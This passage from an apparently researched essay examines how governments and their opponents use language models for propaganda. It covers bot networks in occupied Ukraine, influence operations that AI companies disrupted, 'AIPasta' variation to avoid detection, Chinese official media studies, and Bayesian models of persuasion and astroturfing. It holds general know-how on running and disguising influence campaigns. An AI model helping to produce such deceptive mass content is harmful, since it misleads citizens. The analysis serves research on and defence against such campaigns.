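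The occupied parts of Ukraine are a clearer case of fake accounts posing as citizens under censorship. Russia has blocked Ukrainian television channels there and moved residents onto Russian telecoms networks. *Digital occupation* (2025) is a joint study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and OpenMinds, a company that works with Ukraine and NATO governments. It identified 3,634 automated accounts that posted about 317,000 comments in local channels on the messaging app Telegram between January 2024 and April 2025. Nearly one in six comments mentioned Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky, usually to attack him. Others praised local doctors or the restoration of the water supply, although the water often failed in those towns.

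About a third of the comments were unique. DFRLab infers from strange word choices that the operators used language models to reword a few set messages, and that nobody checked the results. Some comments made no sense, and a few opposed Russia. Most of the accounts left isolated remarks and did not argue with anyone. DFRLab takes this to mean that the aim was to make support for the occupation look normal, whether or not the comments persuaded anyone.

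In the 110 channels that DFRLab examined first, automated accounts wrote 96,684 of 2.9 million comments, or about one in thirty. That is too few to look like a majority, but it is an average, and under one post they wrote five of the six comments. The true share could be higher, because DFRLab looked for accounts that posted very often or repeated themselves, and would have missed more careful ones. The study did not measure whether residents believed the commenters were neighbours.

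The same accounts also addressed Russian citizens. After the terrorist attack on Crocus City Hall, near Moscow, in March 2024, they filled comment sections with praise for the security services. When Ukrainian forces entered Russia's Kursk region that summer, they told people not to panic and said hospitals were working as usual. The Moscow Times (2025) found similar invented residents on VKontakte, a Russian social network, including one who welcomed the felling of trees in the occupied city of Melitopol.

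The operators soon became better at varying their words. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reported that 95% of the Russian bots' comments during Moldova's 2025 election were unique. Moldovans are a foreign audience, but the same operators could do this at home.

### Campaigns for foreign audiences

Much of the evidence about propaganda made with language models comes from campaigns aimed abroad. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of Chinese users. The first, probably staff of a private company that worked for provincial governments, posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. They also wrote to and about Chinese people overseas. The second group criticised American tariffs in several languages. Anthropic's report includes a case in which staff and contractors of Russian state media used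 Claude to draft articles for Moldova, Latin America and Africa. In another, an operation linked to United Arab Emirates officials used Claude against the Muslim Brotherhood and United Nations investigators.

Governments have also begun to automate more than the writing. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026), in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, reported that the two states had used hundreds of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own. The agents, which ran on Chinese models that anyone can download, opened fake accounts, posted from them and coordinated their messages. The reporters relied mainly on unnamed American officials and researchers, who considered the campaigns crude.

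Frenkel and colleagues report that the Iranian agents posed as ordinary Americans and had nearly 80,000 followers. They do not identify the audience of the Chinese campaign. *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026), a statement by the advocacy group Combat Antisemitism Movement, gives figures from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, for what appears to be the same Iranian network. It had 31 Instagram accounts, with about 79,400 followers in total, and four Facebook accounts.

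This is the best evidence so far that automated accounts can build an audience from nothing. The Instagram accounts averaged roughly 2,600 followers each, a modest audience for a state, though respectable for an invented graphic designer. Some of the followers may also have been fake, and followers don't see every post. An Iranian ministry would have less use for such a network at home, where it already has state television and friendly channels.

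In *Cheap Tricks*, a study for the research company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found that influence campaigns had become faster and larger. They recall that researchers had at first expected AI to make campaigns more sophisticated.

### How far the content spread

Investigators often describe an influence operation's reach with the six-category Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. In Category One, content stays within one community on one platform. In Category Two, it either appears on several platforms without catching on or spreads to new communities on a single platform. In Category Three, it has spread through several communities on several platforms, and in Category Four, it has reached mainstream media. In Category Five, celebrities amplify it, and in Category Six, it provokes a policy response or a call for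 violence.

| Operation | Intended audience | Main channel | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts for Kenya's government | Kenyans | Fake accounts on X | One |
| Chinese posts on American technology | Foreign | Fake accounts on X | One |
| French advertising agency's 70 news sites | Six continents | Its own sites and X accounts | Two |
| Election platform for Malaysia | Malaysians | 1,000 fake accounts on X, a fake news site | Two |
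| Iranian exile movement | Iranians at home and abroad | Its own broadcasters and social media | Two |
| Iranian propaganda institutions | Iranians and foreigners | Friendly channels on several platforms | Three |
| Emirati campaign | Foreign | About 300 influencer accounts | Three |
| Fake news for Bangladesh's former ruling party | Rural Bangladeshis | Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | Three |
| Rybar, a Russian network | Russians and foreigners | Large X and Telegram accounts | Three |
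| Russian articles by an invented academic | Foreign (Africa) | African news websites | Four |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Central Africans | FM radio | Four |

Anthropic and OpenAI assigned the ratings in the table based on how the content spread, which is a poor guide to how many people read it. OpenAI put a campaign about a Russian cult leader in Category Four because Argentinian news sites had carried some of its articles, although its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. Rybar stayed in Category Three even though one of its posts had more than 150,000 views.

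The scale also suits covert campaigns abroad better than propaganda at home. Getting an article into a national newspaper is difficult for a foreign operator, but a government that censors the press can order a newspaper to print one, as it does with scripted propaganda. Domestic material can therefore start in Category Four even if no reader has chosen to pass it on.

Anthropic found that most of the content in its cases drew little or no authentic engagement. The French agency, for example, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and got almost no response. Anthropic also found that authentic reach was widest where state media distributed the content, and it lists FM radio, satellite and shortwave radio, and global television. In its case studies, however, the satellite and shortwave radio belong to the Iranian exile movement, not to a state. All of these outlets had audiences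 before they used language models.

Even items published by state media didn't always reach a large audience. One post that Anthropic traced to a Telegram channel in the network of the Russian state news agency Sputnik had about 2,000 views. Anthropic could not tell how much of their total output the Russian outlets had run through Claude, so it is unclear how much the model added to their reach.

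A batch of tweets from the Rybar case comes closer to a controlled comparison, because the same model wrote them for the same purpose on the same occasion. The user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827. The views differ by a factor of about 2,600 and the follower counts by about 700, so the size of each account's audience explains most of the gap, though perhaps not all of it. Six tweets are a small sample, and they did not have identical wording.

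These cases suggest that the campaigns had much more trouble distributing propaganda than writing it. None of them measures whether readers changed their minds, and *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats the effect of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) tested one part of that question on a Russian-linked website that had adopted AI.

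### Why some governments adopt models faster

For *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism*, Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley (2026) conducted 93 interviews about political elites' use of AI in Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey. They found large differences between countries, and local political, economic and social conditions shaped adoption more than the models' technical abilities did. Elites mostly adapted methods they already used, such as bots and "cheapfakes", which are misleading images or recordings made with simple editing.

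These are weakened democracies, most of them far less censored than China or Iran, and interviews can't measure how much AI content each country produced. But other cases fit the explanation. Kenya already had an industry of marketing agencies that paid influencers to push political messages. DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024) describes a pro-government campaign, apparently run with a marketing firm's help, that spread AI-generated images of protesters carrying Russian flags. The Kenyan user in Anthropic's report requested political tweets in batches of 50 and used the same template to advertise shops. Anthropic found no evidence that the government was involved.

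In the Malaysian case, a Turkish company built the platform with Claude and sold access to it. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. Anthropic could not verify the audience figures on the platform's dashboards. A client who pays for influence may be satisfied with a rising graph, as Zhanggong's propaganda office was with a count of posts. Clients who judge propaganda by such figures may adopt language models quickly even if no more citizens read the result.

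### Opponents have the same tools

A government's opponents can use language models as cheaply as the government can. The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exile movement, wants to overthrow the Islamic Republic. Anthropic linked it to an operation in which users had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and then hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also compiled profiles of people inside Iran, some with arrest histories, and made videos in which AI-generated "ordinary Iranians" promoted the movement's programme.

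An exile group has few people who can talk to citizens inside the country all day, so a language model makes up for a more serious shortage of staff there than at a ministry. The group still has trouble reaching those citizens. The fake activist sent one invented news story to just over 30 contacts. To reach a wider audience, the movement relied on its own television, radio and social media, which the Iranian government can try to jam or block. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two, one category below the Iranian state's operation.

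Opponents can also work with hardly any organisation. In Bangladesh, one person used Claude to write at least 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising. The stories were for livestreams aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy, and the operator wanted them simple enough that "even village people understand". Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but no sign that the videos had spread further or that the party was involved.

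Some of a regime's opponents are other states. In October 2025 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, exposed a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to revolt, partly with AI-generated video. Citizen Lab named the network PRISONBREAK and thought its most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a contractor supervised by one. Some posts had tens of thousands of views, but genuine engagement seemed limited.

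Both the government and its opponents can now write as much as they like, so machine-written text doesn't in itself favour the regime. The government keeps its existing advantages: its broadcasters, its control of domestic platforms and its power to punish people for passing on its opponents' messages.

### What the records leave out

An AI company can see only how people use its own models. The Chinese operators ran their models locally, where no foreign company could watch them, and OpenAI learned of their work because one official also used ChatGPT to tidy up reports. If officials had been more careful, OpenAI would have had no evidence of it. Social media companies, security researchers and American intelligence noticed the autonomous campaigns, which also ran on downloaded models.

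The companies also affect the engagement they measure. Anthropic often finds an operation while its users are still preparing it, and in several cases it closed the accounts before they could attract readers, which partly explains the low engagement in those cases. It also chose the most notable and novel cases, so its nine examples aren't typical and can't show how common such operations are.

Careless operations are easier to find. The Rwandan network posted its own instructions, and the accounts in occupied Ukraine were detectable because they posted so much and repeated themselves. Researchers have probably missed the more skilful campaigns, which may also have been more effective.

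The largest gap in the evidence is on domestic propaganda. Western companies and researchers watch X, Facebook and Telegram much more closely than Weibo or Eitaa, and a state that owns a newspaper can have a model write its articles without creating fake accounts that researchers could detect. Recorded Future (2026) notes that Iran's internet blackouts hide much of what the government does with AI during a crisis at home. The poor results of Chinese posts on YouTube are weak evidence of how similar posts do on Weibo, where the state can have replies deleted and the platform can promote the original post.

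## Reaching readers: competing for attention and crowding others out

Chinese officials can see how many people open their posts, and the numbers are often small. Lu and Pan, in *Capturing Clicks* (2020), collected a year of headlines from the WeChat accounts of 213 city governments and looked up the view counts for a sample of 58,711 posts. The median post had 1,319 views, though many Chinese cities have millions of residents. The audience for state television's nightly broadcast fell from 200 to 250 million viewers in the mid-1990s to 55 to 60 million in 2019.

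Lu and Pan point out that the government competes for attention mostly with companies, celebrities and the hundreds of millions of people who post about everyday life. Dissidents are a minor part of the competition. WeChat users sent 45 billion messages a day in 2018, and censors could not remove all the recipes, football scores and other everyday content that draw readers away from party news. A propaganda office can make its own posts more attractive or place them where people will see them. It can also try to keep people from finding particular news that worries the government.

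### Headlines that get clicks

Lu and Pan spent three months alongside the staff who ran government accounts in four places. Superiors ranked the accounts by views and likes, and one office had covered a wall with the 13 headlines that passed 100,000 views in 2018. The staff knew that few people wanted to read about leaders' meetings ("There's no audience for that," one said), but an account that published only lifestyle tips would fail at its official job.

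Editors can use clickbait headlines to attract readers to any article, however dull. These headlines make readers curious by withholding the answer. One city's headline said that the mayor had looked into rural development, then asked where he had gone. Clickbait suits WeChat because users see only a title, a picture and sometimes one line of description before they open a post.

Lu and Pan found clickbait in 70% of the sampled titles, using a broad definition that counted any title with an exclamation mark. When they ignored punctuation and compared three months of titles, they found clickbait in 46% of government titles and 54% of titles from three popular commercial and celebrity accounts.

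The gains were modest. Posts with an exaggerated word in the headline got about 8% more views, or about 105 extra views for the median post. Those with an exclamation mark got 7% more, while those with slang or pronouns got slightly fewer. Even these small gains may overstate the effect, because editors probably save their most dramatic headlines for stories they expect to do well.

A language model could write 50 headlines for every article and learn from the results which kinds people open. That might improve on what the staff do now, but they already think about headlines every day, and social media companies have trained some of them. The government's competitors can also use these models. If every account improves its headlines by the same amount, none will gain readers from the others.

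### Official videos on Douyin's trending page

Official accounts look much more successful on Douyin. In *The Pervasive Presence of Chinese Government Content on Douyin Trending Videos*, Lu and Pan (2022) collected 50,813 videos from the platform's trending page between March and June 2020. Regime-affiliated accounts made 42.5% of the videos that weren't about COVID-19, more than ordinary users (30.8%) or celebrities (14.7%).

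Only a third of these official videos, or about 14% of all trending videos, were propaganda. Lu and Pan counted as propaganda anything about the party, the government or its policies, including notices of road closures, as well as attacks on foreign countries and dissidents. The other official videos included coverage of accidents, celebrity news and human-interest stories such as the largest full moon of the year.

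Videos on the trending page also aren't necessarily popular, because Douyin sometimes lists topics at the state's request. In 2018 it worked with the Ministry of Public Security to promote "Salute my super hero", a topic supporting the police and army. Lu and Pan tested whether propaganda was scarce on the page only because viewers disliked it. They looked at topics that only official accounts had covered, which the state was more likely to have placed there. Propaganda still made up less than half of those videos, so officials seem to publish a lot of non-political material by choice.

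Propagandists may hope that people drawn in by posts about the moon will also read posts about the mayor. The study can't show whether they do, and Lu and Pan warn that viewers may skip the propaganda and take the account less seriously.

Local officials may be better than central ones at making propaganda that people want to watch. In their later study of 5.14 million Douyin videos, Lu and colleagues found that only about 10% of local accounts' videos copied central ones. Central accounts often borrowed from local ones. When a central video matched a local one, the local account had posted it first 55% of the time. The borrowed videos drew more likes, comments and shares than videos the central accounts originated.

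This comparison is a little unfair to the central accounts, because their editors could pick the best of millions of local videos but had to publish their own weaker ones. Still, it suggests that variety in the events filmed attracts viewers. One borrowed video was shaky footage of a firefighter rescuing someone from a flood, and another was security-camera footage of a nine-year-old girl carrying a lost boy to the police. A language model could write many captions for either video, but the appeal came from the event and from someone having filmed it.

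### When entertainment drives readers away

Chinese state media have become more entertaining. In a working paper, *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, Zhang and Liu (2025) used a machine-learning classifier on 7.02 million Weibo posts by 96 state media and government accounts. They estimated that "positive energy" posts rose from less than 5% of the total in 2009 to about 21% in 2023. "Positive energy" is the official term for uplifting stories about heroism, achievement and social harmony.

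To find out whether this softer style attracts readers, Zhang and Liu ran two survey experiments with more than 8,000 Chinese respondents in total. Each respondent saw two headlines and chose one article to read, or neither. Some saw a serious headline about the government's campaign against poverty, "All 832 Poverty-Stricken Counties across The Country Have Been 'Cleared'". Others saw a livelier one about the same campaign, "Zero! Mi-26 Helicopter Built the Road for 1 Year!" When the alternative was an article about the American economy, 49% of those shown the serious headline chose that article, compared with 24% of those shown the lively one.

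Adding pure entertainment didn't help either. When an article about a meteor shower replaced the one on the American economy, it drew readers away from the poverty story without attracting people who would otherwise have read nothing. Zhang and Liu found similar patterns with articles about corruption and the 2022 Winter Olympics.

They then assigned each respondent an article at random, regardless of which one the person had chosen. The style made no measurable difference to people's warmth towards the government or their tolerance of official misinformation. But in real life people choose what to read, so Zhang and Liu combined the two stages to estimate the effect of a whole outlet becoming softer. For an outlet covering the Olympics, they estimated that readers of the most serious version would rate the United States at 34 out of 100, and readers of the most entertaining version at 41.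 The softer outlet was therefore less effective, because the coverage was meant to criticise the United States.

Zhang and Liu's claim that this difference is statistically significant is doubtful. The gap is seven points, and if the two estimates are independent, their published standard errors imply a margin of error of about eight points either way. The evidence that the lively headlines lost readers is much stronger.

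### Why the studies disagree

The two teams measured different behaviour. Lu and Pan counted views by people using WeChat for their own reasons, while Zhang and Liu based their engagement result on choices in a survey. Zhang and Liu also collected likes and comments on the seven million posts, but did not base this result on them. Survey respondents may pick the more respectable article but open the sillier one in private. In a censored state, they may also think it safer to show an interest in the government's achievements.

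The headlines also differed in clarity. An exclamation mark leaves the subject of an article clear, but the helicopter headline doesn't mention poverty, so people who wanted to read about the campaign could easily have missed it. The result may therefore reflect this difference in clarity as much as the difference between a serious and a lively style. Clarity is less likely to be the whole explanation, though, because the result held for other subjects.

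Zhang and Liu assigned headlines at random, whereas Lu and Pan could only compare the ones that editors had chosen. Random assignment rules out the possibility that livelier headlines did better or worse because of the quality of the stories they went with.

Both results can also be true, because a more exciting title could bring a few more people to a post while a general move towards entertainment loses the readers who came for politics. According to Zhang and Liu, the people who chose serious propaganda tended to be older, poorer and less educated, and they were also the people it persuaded. A propaganda office that replaced the serious articles with ones about meteor showers could therefore lose influence even if its views rose. The Douyin figures don't settle this, because the trending page partly reflects what the state asked the platform to show.

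### Making people look

A government can also require people to pay attention. In 2019 the Chinese Communist Party's propaganda department launched Xuexi Qiangguo, an app whose name means roughly "study to make the country strong". Users earn points for reading articles, watching videos and answering quizzes, and many party branches and employers have set targets for their members and staff. Programmers soon published scripts that opened the articles and collected the points automatically.

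A government can force people to use an app whatever the quality of its articles, so better or more plentiful text adds little. Compulsion also gives officials a misleading measure of success, because users earn points when their phones display an article, even if they may not have read it. An AI agent could now open machine-written articles and collect the points with even less effort from the user.

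Controlling rankings and news sources puts less pressure on individuals. Officials can have a topic placed on Douyin's trending list, and the government's list of approved news sources limits what websites may republish. Both make official news more prominent even if no more of it is produced, though people can still scroll past it.

### Fear, friction and flooding

Stopping people from reading something is easier than making them read something else. Margaret Roberts, the political scientist who divided censorship into fear, friction and flooding, argues that governments increasingly rely on friction and flooding because fear has serious drawbacks. A government that punishes every critic has trouble finding out what its citizens are unhappy about, and people can also learn from its threats which subjects matter.

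In her book *Censored* (2018), Roberts likens censorship to a tax on information. Determined readers can get around it, but most people won't bother. This would explain why China leaves holes in its system. Chen and Yang's 2018 draft of *The Impact of Media Censorship* notes that the authorities have temporarily shut off the cheaper virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to reach blocked sites, during the national legislature's annual meeting. The authorities could evidently have blocked more the rest of the year. But businesses needed VPNs, and few other people used them. Only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly bought such tools.

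It is hard to show that friction, and not fear, keeps people away. Roberts set out the two explanations in *Fear or Friction?*, a 2014 UC Irvine School of Law lecture. People have to know about censorship for it to work by fear, whereas friction works best when they don't. Some of her evidence comes from online discussion of self-immolations by Tibetan protesters, which Chinese censors remove very thoroughly. She found more discussion of those that happened at weekends, when fewer censors were at work. The subject was no less dangerous at weekends, so slower deletion explains the difference better than reduced fear does.

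Friction can also go unnoticed. According to *Controlling China's Digital Ecosystem*, people who search for censored news and find nothing relevant may conclude that there is nothing more to know, and so have no reason to pay for a VPN.

The evidence on flooding is weaker. The bursts of posts in the Zhanggong emails are consistent with an attempt to distract people, but the emails can't show whether the posts distracted other users.

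### What students did with an open internet

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when blocked foreign websites become much easier to reach. They recruited 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave a randomly chosen group free software to get past the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. The experiment ran for 18 months, and the researchers could see which foreign sites these students visited. For four months, they also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news, first with newsletters about the sites and then with news quizzes that offered small cash prizes.

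Giving students free access to software that bypasses internet censorship had almost no effect on its own. Nearly half never used the software. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary of the experiment, reports that fewer than 5% of students who received no encouragement used it to read foreign news.

Encouragement had a much larger effect. Students who received it went from almost no time on the Chinese-language website of *The New York Times* to 5.6 minutes a week, compared with an average of 12.9 minutes on the newspaper's site for its American subscribers. The habit lasted after the prizes stopped. During the 50th anniversary of the Cultural Revolution in 2016, which Chinese media barely covered, the encouraged students spent an average of nine minutes on the newspaper's site, compared with about two minutes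 for students given only access, according to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019). By the end of the experiment, about 23% of the newly exposed students were paying for their own access.

Reading the news changed their views. According to SCCEI, newly exposed students were 42% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and reported 21% less trust in China's government. They were also more pessimistic about the economy and 64% more likely to plan to attend graduate school abroad, but they were no more likely to plan to protest.

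Chen and Yang argue that fear can't have been the main reason the other students stayed away, because a few dollars and some newsletters would hardly have overcome it. The students seem to have underestimated how useful they would find the news. They had grown up with Chinese websites that met most of their needs, and they had little reason to miss newspapers they had never read.

The news these students learned did not spread far. If one student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. In Chen and Yang's simulations, this effect was too small to inform the rest of the student population, even if many more students had free access. Also encouraging every student to read foreign news would have informed nearly all of them.

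Uptake was low even though these were students in the capital, who are probably easier to interest in foreign news than most Chinese citizens. If people with free access to foreign newspapers don't open them, the government gains little by crowding them out with official text.

The experiment also suggests how cheap text could help the government's opponents. They could use a language model to write newsletters like Chen and Yang's for millions of people, each matched to the reader's interests. But they would have to deliver the newsletters through platforms the government controls, and readers might trust a stranger's message about foreign news less than one from a university research project.

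### When more posts help

A simple formula shows when flooding could make a difference. Suppose that readers pick posts on some subject at random. If there are *N* official posts and *R* rival posts, the official share of their attention is:

$$\text{share} = \frac{N}{N+R}$$

Writing *k* times as many official posts has exactly the same effect as leaving only one in *k* of the rival ones:

$$\frac{kN}{kN+R} = \frac{N}{N+R/k}$$

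The invented figures below show what this means for a government that writes more, deletes more or does both.

| Invented case | Official posts | Rival posts | Official share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Government writes ten times more | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |
| Government deletes nine tenths of rival posts | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| Government does both | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
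| Both sides write ten times more | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

Writing ten times more raises the government's share of posts by 41 percentage points if it can't delete anything, but by only eight if it has already deleted nine tenths of its rivals' posts. Writing more therefore helps most when governments can't delete posts, for instance because their citizens use foreign platforms. China has the largest known output of fabricated posts, but it should benefit less than most from increasing it because it can delete rivals' posts. Language models also make deletion cheaper, which would further reduce the value of extra posts.

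The result also depends on which posts the propaganda competes with. Officials fabricated only about one in 380 posts across Chinese commercial sites, and writing ten times as many would raise their share to 2.6%. But a few hundred posts could be most of what people find to read on one subject in one evening. Flooding therefore makes more sense as a response to particular events than as a way to dominate the whole internet.

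Of the cases in the table, language models make the last one more likely, because everyone can produce text more easily, including people with no political aim. Koetse (2026), in a newsletter on Chinese social media, describes low-effort AI content flooding video feeds, some of it made to stir up controversy and collect clicks. When a propaganda office multiplies its output, advertisers and people posting for amusement may have done the same.

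Real readers don't pick posts at random. A platform can show one post to millions of people and another to nobody, so a favourable ranking can be worth more than thousands of extra posts. If readers get bored and learn to skip nine out of ten official posts, writing 1,000 of them has the effect of writing 100, and the government's share falls back to 50%. Readers can also block accounts that annoy them, and a government can block a whole website, which removes far more rival material than deleting posts one by one. The formula also treats attention as fixed, but people who see a subject fill up with slogans may stop reading about it, which is what a government wants if it is trying to distract them.

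### Flooding where governments can't delete

Russian bots fit the formula's prediction. *Why Botter* (Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues, 2022) studied pro-government bots on Russian-language Twitter, a foreign platform where the Russian government could not simply delete what it disliked. The bots reacted more strongly when opposition accounts were unusually busy online than when there were street protests. One would expect the opposite if their main purpose had been to discourage people from marching. The pattern suggests that their operators were competing for space on the platform, but it doesn't show whether ordinary users saw or read less of the opposition as a result.

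Taiwan is a harder test of flooding because its government is democratic and much of the material comes from outside. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 35 people there, including fact-checkers, journalists and officials, around the presidential election of January 2024. The interviewees had expected convincing fake videos of candidates, but they worried more about efforts to distort which stories people saw, whether or not the stories were false.

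One method was "AIPasta", researchers' name for using a language model to give each account a differently worded version of the same message. Propagandists have long posted identical messages from many accounts, a practice known as copypasta. Daepp and colleagues describe flurries of AIPasta posts after the English version of a Taiwanese government alert wrongly called a satellite a missile. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, called the effect "crowding out" and compared it to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone sends a website so many requests that real visitors can't get through.

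Models also removed some of the clues that had exposed foreign accounts. Taiwan uses traditional Chinese characters and mainland China uses simplified ones, and mistakes in converting between them used to reveal operators. Ethan Tu, the founder of Taiwan AI Labs, noticed accounts arguing on a Taiwanese forum and, at the same time, in English in the United States. He thought real Taiwanese users could not have switched languages so quickly and so well.

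Daepp and colleagues also interviewed 37 people in India, some of whom made political content themselves. One influencer said that if the captions for a hashtag campaign were too similar, people would notice and call it sponsored, and that ChatGPT provided more variety than a hired writer. Campaigns still paid people to post, probably because Indian labour was cheap and the accounts needed someone to run them.

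These interviews are good evidence of what propagandists do and why, but weaker evidence of what flooding achieves, since the Taiwanese interviewees' job was to look for manipulation and nobody measured how much real discussion the posts displaced. The findings also come from two democracies. In China, a platform can leave officials' repetitive posts up, so avoiding detection by the platform matters less there, though avoiding detection by readers could still matter a good deal.

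### Is flooding harder to notice than deletion?

The best argument for using cheap machine-written text in a state that can censor is that people notice when something disappears. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, studied China's block of Instagram in September 2014, during pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong. The government wanted to keep out pictures of the protests, but the block gave people with little interest in politics a reason to get around the firewall. Many users got VPNs so that they could keep sharing photographs, and once they had the software, many of them visited other blocked websites for the first time, as Chen and Yang also note.

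A flood of posts would have left Instagram accessible and given its users no new reason to buy a VPN. Language models make flooding more attractive because they can produce the posts within minutes and word each one differently. After the Shanshan riots, the Zhanggong office took two and a half hours to report its first few hundred posts, which is long enough for a rumour to reach most of the people who will ever hear it.

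However, the argument applies to fewer cases than it first seems to. Instagram's users noticed the block because it took away something they used every day. The students in Chen and Yang's study had lived without *The New York Times* for years and showed no sign of missing it. If a filter stops a post before anyone has read it, only the writer knows, so other people don't know to look for it. This kind of deletion is at least as hard to notice as flooding, and it is more thorough, because someone who searches for a buried post may still find it.

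Readers can also notice flooding. The accounts in occupied Ukraine repeated themselves and sometimes made no sense, and a sudden burst of cheerful posts about economic development on the night of a riot could make people wonder what had happened. Better models reduce the repetition and nonsense, but they don't make the timing or the change of subject less suspicious.

Flooding has its clearest advantage over deletion when many people have already seen the news but have not yet decided how important it is, as might happen with a local accident or a rumour about a bank. Deleting the news would be conspicuous, while a few hours of varied and plausible posts could draw attention away from it at very little cost. It would be much harder to distract people from an event that they have seen for themselves or that affects their families, because they would know what to search for and whom to ask.

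## What audiences do with a message they know is official

Someone who reads in a government newspaper that the government is doing well learns very little, because the paper would have printed the same article if the government were doing badly. Economists call a reader who reasons this way Bayesian, after Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence. Few people do the calculation, but many in censored states give official praise little weight out of habit. More praise won't persuade them. Propaganda can still affect them if they don't know where it comes from, or if it works without their believing it.

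### Why constant praise proves nothing

Bayes's rule is easiest to use with odds. If citizens think there is a 30% chance that their government is competent, the odds are 3 to 7. After they read an article that praises the government, the odds become:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{praise} \mid \text{competent})}{P(\text{praise} \mid \text{incompetent})}$$

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, compares how often praise appears when the government is competent with how often it appears when it isn't. If state media always praise the government, the ratio is 1 and belief stays at 30%, however many articles citizens read.

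The government can do better by allowing some criticism. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works through the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a case and must report the result to a judge. The same numbers fit a government and its newspapers. Suppose readers start with a 30% belief that the government is competent, and the papers always praise a competent government but praise an incompetent one only three times in seven. Praise is then 7/3 times as likely if the government is competent, so reading it raises their belief to 50%.

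| What the papers do | How often they praise | Belief after praise | Belief after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always praise | 100% | 30% | No criticism appears |
| Praise an incompetent government 3 times in 7 | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| Praise only a competent government | 30% | 100% | 0% |

Average belief is 30% in every row, so no policy improves citizens' opinion of the government on the whole. The government gains by changing how often they cooperate. Suppose citizens cooperate with a new policy if they think the government is at least 50% likely to be competent. They never cooperate under constant praise, but do so 30% of the time if the papers are honest and 60% of the time under the policy in the middle row. In the original example, the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty.

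This result assumes that the sender, like the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, can't conceal or change the result of the investigation. States that censor the press find this assumption hard to meet. An incompetent government can stop its newspaper from publishing a critical article, and readers who expect this will go back to ignoring the newspaper's praise.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers the cases in between, such as a central bank report that sometimes follows an official method and sometimes contains whatever the country's leader wants, when readers can't tell which. Suppose a newspaper is honest except that the leader replaces its article with praise half the time. An incompetent government then gets praise half the time, so praise raises citizens' belief that the government is competent only to 46%. Citizens cooperate only if that belief reaches 50%, so the praise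 achieves nothing. To reach 50%, the leader would have to leave the paper alone at least four times in seven.

Some governments have good reasons to accept less credibility. In the model in *Government control of the media* (Gehlbach and Sonin, 2014), bias is greater when the government wants citizens to act in ways that serve its political aims but may not serve their own interests. In an earlier draft, Gehlbach and Sonin (2008) found that a large advertising market reduces bias in both state and private media, though it also gives the government more reason to nationalise private outlets. Neither factor depends much on the price of text. A language model can write praise of the government more cheaply, but that praise becomes credible only if the government also allows criticism.

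### Ten voices from one script

Readers discount official praise because they know who wrote it. Astroturfing hides the author and also makes one message look like many. Suppose an ordinary person is 1.2 times as likely to post a favourable comment if the government is competent than if it isn't. One such comment raises a reader's belief that the government is competent from 30% to 34%. Ten independent comments multiply the odds by about 6.2 (1.2 to the tenth power) and raise that belief to 73%. But if ten accounts post one person's script, the ten comments carry no more information than one, and they carry none if that person works for the government.

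People often treat repeated information as independent even when they know enough to correct for the repetition. The economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested this in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Participants estimated a hidden number from several computer-generated reports. Some received independent reports, while others received reports from intermediaries who had averaged the readings so that one reading influenced every report. Participants knew how the reports were made. Many still treated them as independent and gave the shared reading too much weight, though others corrected for it almost perfectly.

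Propaganda should produce more of these errors than the laboratory, because nobody tells readers which comments share an author. Identical wording used to be a clue to shared authorship, but language models remove it. However, readers can also become suspicious when everyone agrees. Suppose an ordinary commenter praises a competent government 60% of the time and an incompetent one 50% of the time, which gives the same ratio of 1.2. Suppose also that some readers start out believing there is a small chance that all the comments come from one script, which always praises the government. These invented figures show what such readers would believe after seeing only favourable comments.

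| Favourable comments | Reader with no suspicion | Reader who puts the chance of a script at 1% | Reader who puts it at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 34% | 33% |
| 6 | 56% | 49% | 35% |
| 10 | 73% | 38% | 31% |
| 20 | 94% | 30% | 30% |

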